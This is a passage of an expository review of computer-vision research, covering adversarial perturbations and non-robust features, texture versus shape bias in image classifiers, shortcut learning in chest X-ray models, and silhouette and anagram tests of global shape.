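Relying on a feature that an opponent can reverse now raises the loss, so the network learns to rely on it less. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step version of this training on handwritten digits. It cut the error rate on perturbed digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, while training on digits with random noise of the same size left it between 86 and 91 percent.

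Ilyas and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 by changing pictures up to the limit used for the relabelled pictures. An ordinary network classified none of the changed pictures correctly, while an adversarially trained network classified 70.9 percent correctly. On unaltered pictures, the adversarially trained network was 90.8 percent accurate, compared with 95.3 percent for the ordinary one, as one would expect if it had stopped using features that help.

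They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the pictures. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted it until the last layer of features in an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the original. The resulting "robustified" training set should contain mainly the features that network uses. Model metamers, which other researchers have shown to people, are made by a similar matching procedure.

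A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way classified 85.4 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. When the pictures were changed by up to half the usual limit, its accuracy was 48.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for a network trained on the original pictures. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network for the matching instead, accuracy on the changed pictures was 0.8 percent. So the vulnerability depends partly on the data, not only on the network's design or the training procedure.

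This part of the work has held up less well than the relabelling experiment. Crawford and colleagues repeated it with an attack that could change every colour value by up to a set number of brightness steps, and measured how often ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, still gave the right label on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered | Up to 3 steps | Up to 8 steps | Up to 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
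| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

The robustified set gives real protection at 3 steps but almost none at 8. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found something similar with AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. With up to 4 steps allowed, a network trained on their robustified pictures was right about 12 percent of the time. Crawford and colleagues trace the problem to non-robust features that remain in the pictures. A new network can match a robust network's responses without computing them in the same robust way.

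The table also gives a fair idea of how robust image classifiers were in early 2026, more than twelve years after Szegedy and colleagues described the problem. Its results are for one medium-sized network on tiny pictures in ten categories, and they are not the best achieved. An ordinary network still had almost no resistance to changes of 3 steps in 255. Adversarial training helped a great deal, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about six percentage points, and its protection mostly failed once the limit rose to 16 steps.

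### Why perturbations carry over to other networks

A perturbation made for one network often causes errors in another. In early work, Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations made for one small digit classifier caused a classifier with layers of a different size to mislabel 20.3 percent of the digits, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Some perturbations also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

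If perturbations exploit patterns in the data, that would explain why the same perturbation can mislead separately trained networks. When a faint pattern really does go with cats in photographs, separately trained networks will tend to learn it, and reversing the pattern will mislead all the networks that learned it. Accidents of training are a weaker explanation because they should differ from one network to another.

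Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks of five different designs on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50, to see how much each could learn from the ResNet-50's non-robust features. The designs that learned more were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. This trend fits the explanation, though it rests on only five designs.

### Perturbations with nothing to learn in them

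Nakkiran showed that there is another kind of perturbation, which teaches a new network nothing useful. To make one, he trained ten extra networks on the same task and looked for changes that would make

loss of the target label on the attacked network + average loss of the true label on the ten others

as small as possible. The change has to alter one network's answer while the other ten go on giving the right one.

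With up to 8 brightness steps allowed, this worked on the attacked network 98.6 percent of the time. On a newly trained network not used in the search, the same changes produced the target label only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary perturbations.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his perturbations. The new network gave the correct label for 2.5 percent of the ordinary test pictures and the shifted label for 75.9 percent. It had learned to call birds "cats", as a person would have from the same labels. With ordinary perturbations of the same size, the figures were 23.7 and 40.4 percent, so even then the network learned more about the visible content than about the hidden patterns. The influence of non-robust features relative to visible ones evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

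Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier could solve this task and withstand very large changes to the pictures. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart reversed almost all of its answers. The network had still been robust after a single pass over the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

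Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They replied that they had meant to show that useful features cause some adversarial examples, not all, and that removing the "bugs" would therefore not solve the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither carry over to other networks nor teach them anything, which fits their explanation of why ordinary perturbations do both.

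Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights, and compared the copies' average answer before and after each successful perturbation:

score = (change in the copies' answer) / (typical difference in their answers between ordinary pictures of the two categories).

A score near 1 means the copies respond to the perturbed bird about as they would to a cat, so the perturbation has changed features that the copies share. A score near 0 means the perturbation works only on the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs".

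For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3 percent of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 when the limit was 1 brightness step. The share fell to 39.6 percent at 3 steps, 14.5 percent at 5 and 0.2 percent at 8. Very small perturbations mostly exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly change features in the data. At 8 steps, a common limit in research, the account of Ilyas and colleagues covers nearly every case.

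Crawford and colleagues also tested both kinds of perturbation by applying the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to the perturbed pictures. The network still gave the target label 95.1 percent of the time with ordinary perturbations, but with perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, it gave 85.7 percent of the pictures their original label again.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly, removed many of the bugs without making the features more robust. At a limit of 1 step, it cut the share of low scores from 64.3 to 27.8 percent. But the smallest change that altered shared features stayed at about 3 steps, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

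The score is based on the assumption that copies with different starting weights learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for some designs and data, and that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of perturbation.

### Do the features help with anything else?

Ilyas and colleagues tested non-robust features only for predicting labels. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a real feature should help under other kinds of training too. They trained networks on pictures whose useful features were mostly non-robust, with labels and with three self-supervised methods, including a masked autoencoder. For each method, they compared a linear probe's accuracy with the accuracy the same method achieved on ordinary pictures.

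Li, Wang and colleagues compared three training methods on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Training with labels kept 64.5 percent of the usual accuracy, a diffusion model kept 14.1 percent, and contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of a picture, kept 7.4 percent. With robustified pictures instead, the same methods kept 88.0, 86.1 and 77.5 percent. Perturbations transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

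This is good evidence that non-robust features are narrower than features such as the outline of a dog, though they still plainly predict labels. The result may also partly reflect what the self-supervised methods ignore. A network that restores missing patches gains very little from reproducing a faint pattern, because an error of two brightness steps adds almost nothing to a squared-error loss.

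Another possibility is that many non-robust features are fragments of things people do recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a network might respond to a small part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a fragment is hard to recognise by itself and easy to alter, but it belongs to a larger pattern that people recognise and that is harder to alter. The researchers trained networks on relabelled pictures, so that only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on robustified pictures, where only robust features should be useful. The networks should have failed if the two kinds of feature were unrelated, but they did not.

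With random targets, the networks scored 21 to 23 percent on the CIFAR-10 pictures that came from robust networks. With fixed targets, which rule out the leakage that Goh found, they scored 11 to 14 percent, slightly above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues argue that without any overlap the fixed-target networks should have scored below 10 percent, because they had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. The overlap therefore seems real, but this test leaves its size uncertain.

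*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes more direct evidence. A single network's perturbation usually looks like noise. When the researchers averaged several networks' perturbations for the same picture, shapes that people could recognise began to appear, including one like a frog. Perturbations may therefore look meaningless partly because they contain noise specific to one network, which averaging removes.

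### How people respond to the same images

If people can recognise some of these patterns, the patterns might affect them too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses two experiments on this in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that could mislead people who had only a limited time to look. In one example, people often took an altered cat for a dog. This suggests that human vision and artificial networks share some weaknesses, at least when people see an image only briefly.

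Zhou and Firestone (2019) mostly used nonsense images, patterns that a network confidently labels as an object but in which people see none. They gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a computer would have picked. For most of the images, people chose the computer's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people, but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

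The guessing experiment is weaker evidence about non-robust features than it may seem, because choosing the most likely label for a visible pattern is different from detecting a change of two brightness steps in a photograph of a bird. It is still evidence that people can make sense of some of a network's errors.

### Real regularities or artefacts

According to Buckner, a non-robust feature could be signal, noise or an artefact. Signal here means a real property of cats, and noise means an accident of the training pictures. The relabelling experiment rules out pure noise, since noise would not help with new photographs. But he argues that this does not show that the features are signal, because they could be artefacts.

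A lens flare is an artefact of the camera. It is not present in the scene, but it is useful for prediction because it reliably indicates where the light sources are. Buckner describes how, on sunny days, the flickering light in one German forest on his cycling route reliably brought on the visual disturbance of a migraine. The disturbance perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it was not a property of the forest. Non-robust features could similarly be artefacts that arise when a certain kind of network processes a certain kind of image.

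They could also be real properties that people cannot perceive. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to a person may have striking contrasts for a bird. Those contrasts are real, and anyone trying to understand the birds' mating displays would need to know about them.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds examined after that date to be green. W. V. Quine explained this by saying that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. This gives some reason to trust the features people notice, but no reason to think the ones they miss are useless. A network trained on labels has no such evolutionary history and may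 learn to use different features.

He proposes some ways of telling artefacts from real properties. One is to work out which design choices in a network produce which features, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to a particular step in the network that made them. Another is to see whether using the feature helps someone change the thing itself and not just predict it. The migraine fails this test because treating it would not have changed the forest.

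He also suggests looking for the same feature with many different methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear with the others. Later experiments partly test this, with mixed results. Networks of different designs learn many of the same non-robust features from labelled pictures, which suggests that the features are not just a product of one design. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the features lose most of their usefulness when the kind of training changes, which makes them look more like artefacts of learning from labels. Texture also predicts labels, and people can see it clearly.

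## Pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks classify images by texture or by shape. They altered a photograph of a cat to give it the texture of elephant skin. A person still sees a cat. A standard ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 71.1 percent to "tabby cat" for an ordinary photograph of the cat, but for the altered one it assigned 63.9 percent to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a swan.

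Texture here means a fine surface pattern that looks much the same all over, such as fur or wrinkled skin. Shape means an object's contours, including those inside its outline.

### Making and scoring the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of another picture. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until it meets two conditions. In the deeper layers of a trained network, the new image must produce about the same response at each position as the cat photograph does. For every pair of filters i and j, it must also match the elephant skin on this average:

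G(i, j) = average over all positions of (response of filter i × response of filter j).

These averages record which lines and shades occur together, but not where. The wrinkles therefore spread over whatever layout the cat photograph supplies.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its "texture" was a picture crowded with bottles. They kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly. They combined every shape category with every texture category five times, which gave 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 pictures. They did not count the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

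Ten people took the main test. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, received the same pictures, and the researchers converted their 1,000 labels into the 16 categories.

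The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network labels 20 pictures by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60) = 25 percent.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet (the 2012 contest winner) | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

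The gap between people and networks is very large. Much deeper networks also leaned towards texture, as did a network trained on a different collection of photographs. When the researchers told ten other people to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, they still leaned substantially towards shape.

The formula leaves out the 20 answers that matched neither cue. A network with 5 shape answers, 15 texture answers and 80 that match neither also scores 25 percent, although it recognises much less. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a network could get a high shape bias by labelling a few pictures by shape and answering nonsense for the rest.

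Networks miss both the shape and the texture in most of these pictures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, their first choice matched the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent, on average. When only the test's own categories were allowed, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. These averages correspond to a shape bias of 16 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, so the scoring method alone can greatly change the measured bias.

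Kim and colleagues also reduced the numerical precision of the weights in several ResNets in steps, from 32 bits to 2. The networks became worse at recognising ordinary photographs, yet their shape bias on the original test rose. The cruder weights are unlikely to have made them better at recognising shapes.

### Training on repainted photographs

To test whether a convolutional network can learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every picture in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This kept most of the large contours but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the original pictures. The same network design can therefore learn to favor either shape or texture, depending on the training pictures.

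The network trained only on stylised pictures labelled 60.2 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for the network trained on ordinary ones. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones brought accuracy up to 76.7 percent. It also raised the network's score on a standard test of finding objects in photographs from 70.7 to 75.1.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that training on both ordinary and stylised pictures made a network more robust. On a benchmark with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, snow and blur, it lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. They credit this to the network's use of shape, which stays recognisable when damage ruins fine texture. But the network trained only on stylised pictures, which had a shape bias of 81 percent, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the one trained only on ordinary pictures. It did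 better on noise but worse on blur. Shape bias alone evidently doesn't make a network robust, and the variety of the combined training set may explain part of the gain.

### Why a network would settle on texture

Texture may be enough to classify many ordinary ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that cannot use any pattern wider than 9 pixels, which is far too small to include the outline of a cat. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of these pictures. When trained and tested on stylised pictures instead, it reached only 10.0 percent by the same measure, while a normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0 percent.

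In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on the training pictures and on similar test pictures but fails under different conditions. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear in the other corners, because it had learned the positions. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

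Animals also take shortcuts. Rats in one maze told the coloured paints apart by smell, which made them appear to distinguish subtle colours despite their poor colour vision.

A network that learns an easy cue early will probably learn less from other cues, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the remaining error. A network guessing evenly among 1,000 labels gives the right one a probability of 0.001, which leaves an error of 0.999. If learning texture has raised that probability to 0.98, the error is 0.02, and the gradient for learning about shape from that picture is about a fiftieth of what it was at the start.

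A shortcut can do harm in medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital helped greatly in predicting pneumonia. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from these two sources, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right.

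Zech and colleagues measured how often a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network trained on X-rays from two hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the new X-rays from the first two hospitals.

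They then built training sets in which 5 percent of the patients overall had pneumonia, and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5 percent at both, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain because they are based on 39 cases of pneumonia, but the results are strong evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

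The problem persists in newer medical models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that ten large, publicly available models for tissue images all strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from their vectors than the type of cancer was.

Elephant skin is a less clear case than the metal token, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, because wrinkled grey skin is a property of elephants wherever they are photographed. A classifier that relies on this texture fails mainly when someone edits a picture to put it on another animal, such as a cat.

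### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict pictures were unfair to the networks. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so a network whose answer counts as "texture" may be relying on any of the three. It also covers the background, so the texture category fills more of the picture than the shape category. Human participants answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

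A control experiment in the original study gives some support to the point about backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the silhouette of another object and left the background white. The networks still favoured texture, but less than before. People still went mostly by shape, though they had the same icons as before.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the test measures which cue a network follows when two disagree, not how much it depends on each cue in normal photographs. To measure this dependence, they removed one cue at a time from 800 pictures in 16 categories. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept strong edges. Cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroyed global shape, the overall arrangement of the object. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the contour of an ear. Twenty people took the same test, this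 time choosing from an alphabetical list of names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and the networks kept.

| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
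| Vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. People also found the 6 by 6 pictures the hardest, but did far better on them than the network.

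A weakness of this comparison is that the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Shuffling could therefore reduce a network's accuracy more simply because it does more damage to the image.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each one. If J stands for this ratio, then

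damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures).

A treatment that lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.5 therefore has a damage score of 0.25. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with a distortion that bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. At similar damage scores, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy after blurring than after bending, so texture now mattered more than shape, reversing the earlier order.

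This does not settle the matter either. The damage score depends on the chosen measurements, which may not reflect what a network loses. Blurring also weakened the contours, and bending keeps neighbouring parts of an object together, so it preserves much of the local shape that shuffling destroys. Both results could be correct for the treatments used. In both, the networks perform much worse when images lose small-scale detail, whether surface patterns or short pieces of contour.

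### Cues that people can recognise

Kim and colleagues asked whether people can even make out the cues in the original conflict pictures. They had 88 participants identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.728 for the shapes in the original pictures and 0.294 for the textures. If people used all 16 categories equally often, a kappa of 0.294 would mean that two participants chose the same texture label about a third of the time.

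This casts some doubt on the human score of 96 percent. People may have answered by shape partly because they couldn't recognize the texture, which would also explain why they did so even when told to choose the texture. The same doubt doesn't apply to the networks, since they often did give the texture's label.

The replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures that show either a clean shape or a clean texture. Kappa rose to 0.984 for the shapes and 0.797 for the textures. The test also uses a different score. If the right label is a network's first choice it earns 1, if second 1/2, and if hundredth 1/100. Averaging these over the shape pictures gives shape sensitivity, and averaging over the texture pictures gives texture sensitivity. Then

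texture preference = texture sensitivity / (texture sensitivity + shape sensitivity).

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the original.

The new figure does not directly correct the old one, because Kim and colleagues changed the objects as well as the pictures. They took shapes from objects that are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and textures from things that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. No picture contains conflicting shape and texture cues. A score near one half therefore means that the network recognises these shapes about as well as these textures. When the two cues conflict, the network could still go by the texture, such as the elephant skin.

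### Training recipe, design and size

Two rows of the table from Burgert and colleagues show the same ResNet-50 design trained in different ways, which allows a clean comparison of training recipes. Modern training, with more varied alterations of the pictures and a longer schedule, raised the accuracy kept without local shape from 28 to 62 percent. The vision transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, so on this test training mattered more than the choice between these two designs. Modern recipes don't always help, as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 show. Learning from captions also seems to make networks use shape more like people do.

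The measured effect of a training method can depend on the test. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 look much more shape-biased on the original conflict pictures. But Kim and colleagues, using their own pictures, found no significant change in the model's preference between shape and texture, and no increase in its sensitivity to either.

Larger models may use shape and texture more as people do. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that a very large vision transformer matched the human balance of shape and texture better than any earlier model. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models are more shape-biased than the vision encoders inside them, and that rewording the question can shift the bias, but only within a limited range.

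A higher shape bias does not always make a network's mistakes more like a person's. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured whether networks and people made mistakes on the same conflict pictures, again with a kappa score. As shape bias rose from 20.5 to 81.4 percent across four networks, kappa rose from 0.066 to 0.195, a clear increase that still left agreement low. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), extra training on altered pictures raised a ResNet's shape bias but made its errors less like people's.

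### A visual diet modelled on infancy

Newborns have blurry sight, with weak colour and little sensitivity to contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this poor early sight helps people learn to use shape. They collected decades of measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and altered a network's training pictures to match how sight develops. In one version, each pass over the training data represented two months of life.

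The amount of blur depends on visual acuity. For a picture w pixels wide,

blur width = 4 × (1/30) × w / (100 × acuity).

Someone with an acuity of 1/30 has to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can make out at 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about 9 pixels. At normal adult acuity the blur is 0.3 pixels, which is hardly noticeable. The pictures start out grey, and colour is gradually mixed in.

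The program imitates weak contrast sensitivity by splitting each picture into waves of different widths and deleting those weaker than a threshold, which falls as the simulated child ages. Strong waves mostly carry the large structures, so early in training the network receives the broad layout of an object without most of its surface detail.

Lu and colleagues trained several versions of ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34 percent and an accuracy of 63.0 percent. The version of the training diet that favoured accuracy raised these to 70 percent and 65.0 percent. A version that favoured shape reached a shape bias of 90 percent, which is within the human range. A middle version reached 83 percent but lost about four points of accuracy.

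Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but contrast mattered much more. The full diet gave a shape bias of 85 percent, compared with 73 percent for contrast development alone, 41 percent for blur alone and 34 percent for ordinary training. The order of the pictures also mattered. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the ages, so that the network received the same mixture of clear and degraded pictures in random order.

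Lu and colleagues chose the settings of the diet partly by the shape bias they produced, so the conflict pictures are no longer an independent test of these networks. They tried various combinations on a small collection of pictures and picked three that balanced shape bias against accuracy in different ways. The same settings then worked on ecoset, on ImageNet and with eight other network designs, so the effect is not limited to one collection.

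A better test hides abstract shapes in the layout of a scene, where people recognise them easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape 8.7 percent of the time, and one trained on stylised photographs 14.3 percent, despite its high shape bias. A network trained on the version of the diet that favoured shape reached 36.2 percent. Training on stylised photographs had mostly taught the network to ignore surface patterns, which is only part of perceiving an overall shape. The diet also made networks more resistant to adversarial perturbations, raising accuracy against one strong attack from 11 to 39 percent.

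### What survives of the claim

Standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classify by texture when style transfer gives a picture the shape of one object and the texture of another. None of the later work overturns that observation, and Gavrikov and colleagues still listed it among the well-documented biases of vision models in November 2026. How much the networks differ from people is less certain, because the pictures favoured texture and people found many of the textures hard to name.

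Convolutional networks do use shape, since a standard ResNet-50 does very badly on pictures whose local contours have been removed. Their design doesn't force them to prefer texture, because training a ResNet-50 on stylised pictures, or on images modelled on what an infant sees, can make it rely much more on shape. Whether such a network needs texture more than shape in normal photographs is still open, because the answer has changed with the method of removing each cue. It is safer to say that these networks depend more than people do on small-scale detail.

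Some current vision-language models differ from people in a similar way. Gavrikov and colleagues combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another and asked models and people to name what they saw. People chose the coarse object 79.5 percent of the time. Four models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families did so between 42 and 60 percent of the time. Telling the models which of the two to use shifted their answers by only 7 to 15 percentage points.

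Texture is sometimes the better feature to use. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depend on it heavily, which makes sense when the task is to tell farmland from housing. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary ImageNet-trained network with one whose filters covered a wider area, which makes it rely more on shape. They retrained only the last layer for each task. The shape-biased network was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one on sketches, but it was less accurate on dog breeds, where the coat is often the best clue (45.0 percent, compared with 71.5 percent).

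## Silhouettes, outlines and rearranged parts

People can recognise a bear from a solid black silhouette, without fur, colour or background. A silhouette contains both local shape, such as the curve of an ear, and global shape, such as the position of the ears relative to the legs. To use global shape, a program must relate distant regions of the image. The standard convolutional networks in the texture experiments depended heavily on small-scale detail, but they might also have used global shape.

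### Scrambled silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested whether AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper convolutional network, use an object's global shape. They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, giving a teapot, for example, the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's top label matched the shape for 5 of these images and the texture for 4. On average, the shape's label ranked 209th out of 1,000, compared with about 500th by chance, so shape had some influence, mostly for manufactured objects. The shape's label was among the top five labels for 7 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 1 of the 20 animals.

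The networks failed completely on glass figurines and outline drawings but classified some black silhouettes correctly. Baker and colleagues suspected that local details of the contour were enough to recognize these. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, describes two tests of this idea. The researchers first rearranged the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28 percent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead changed the local contour and kept the global shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the pictures.

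Together, the two results are good evidence that these networks relied on local contours. Baker and colleagues also discuss a general weakness of such tests, which they call the latency problem: a network may have information about global shape that stronger cues normally mask. Silhouettes remove the competing cues of texture and background, but not local edges. The tests also started with silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which may have favoured objects with one very distinctive detail.

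Nicholas Baker and James Elder followed this up in 2022 with animal silhouettes they called "Frankensteins". They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, so that every leg was intact but in the wrong place. The altered animals confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues point out that the flip doesn't change a symmetrical shape, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

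Some evidence from the same period favoured the networks. Mooney images are photographs of faces reduced to pure black and white, which removes most of the local detail and leaves the viewer to fill in the missing contours. Zeman, Leers and Op de Beeck (2022) found that two convolutional networks, one trained on general objects and one on faces, could fill them in. Faces may be an unusually easy case, though, because eyes, nose and mouth always have nearly the same layout.

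### A classifier that ignores positions

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a classifier that cannot use arrangement at all. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered so that each of its final features depends on only a small patch of the picture. The network works out how strongly each patch points to each label, then takes the average:

score for a label = average over all patches of (evidence for that label in the patch).

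Suppose a picture had only three patches. One shows whiskers and contributes 6 points for "cat", one shows fur and contributes 3, and one shows carpet and contributes 0. The score is the average, 3, wherever the patches are. The network therefore cannot take into account that the whiskers are next to the nose or that the tail is at the other end.

The network with a 9-pixel limit that Geirhos and colleagues tested was a BagNet. Each of its patches covers less than 0.2 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image, yet its five guesses included the correct label for 70.0 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 84.7 percent for the winner of the 2012 contest and 0.5 percent for random guessing. A program can therefore find most of ImageNet's labels without using global shape, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn how parts fit together.

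BagNet's accuracy doesn't show that ordinary networks work this way, since a normal ResNet-50 can combine distant regions. People also do well on photographs with the pieces shuffled, as Burgert and colleagues found. Scrambling lowered people's accuracy much more in the silhouette experiment, because a silhouette has no eyes, fur or colour to go by. A good test of arrangement needs pictures that can't be recognised from anything else.

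### Two objects from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues built such a test from visual anagrams, pictures whose pieces form a different picture when rearranged. In one pair, the same 16 square pieces make a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same brushstrokes and shades of grey.

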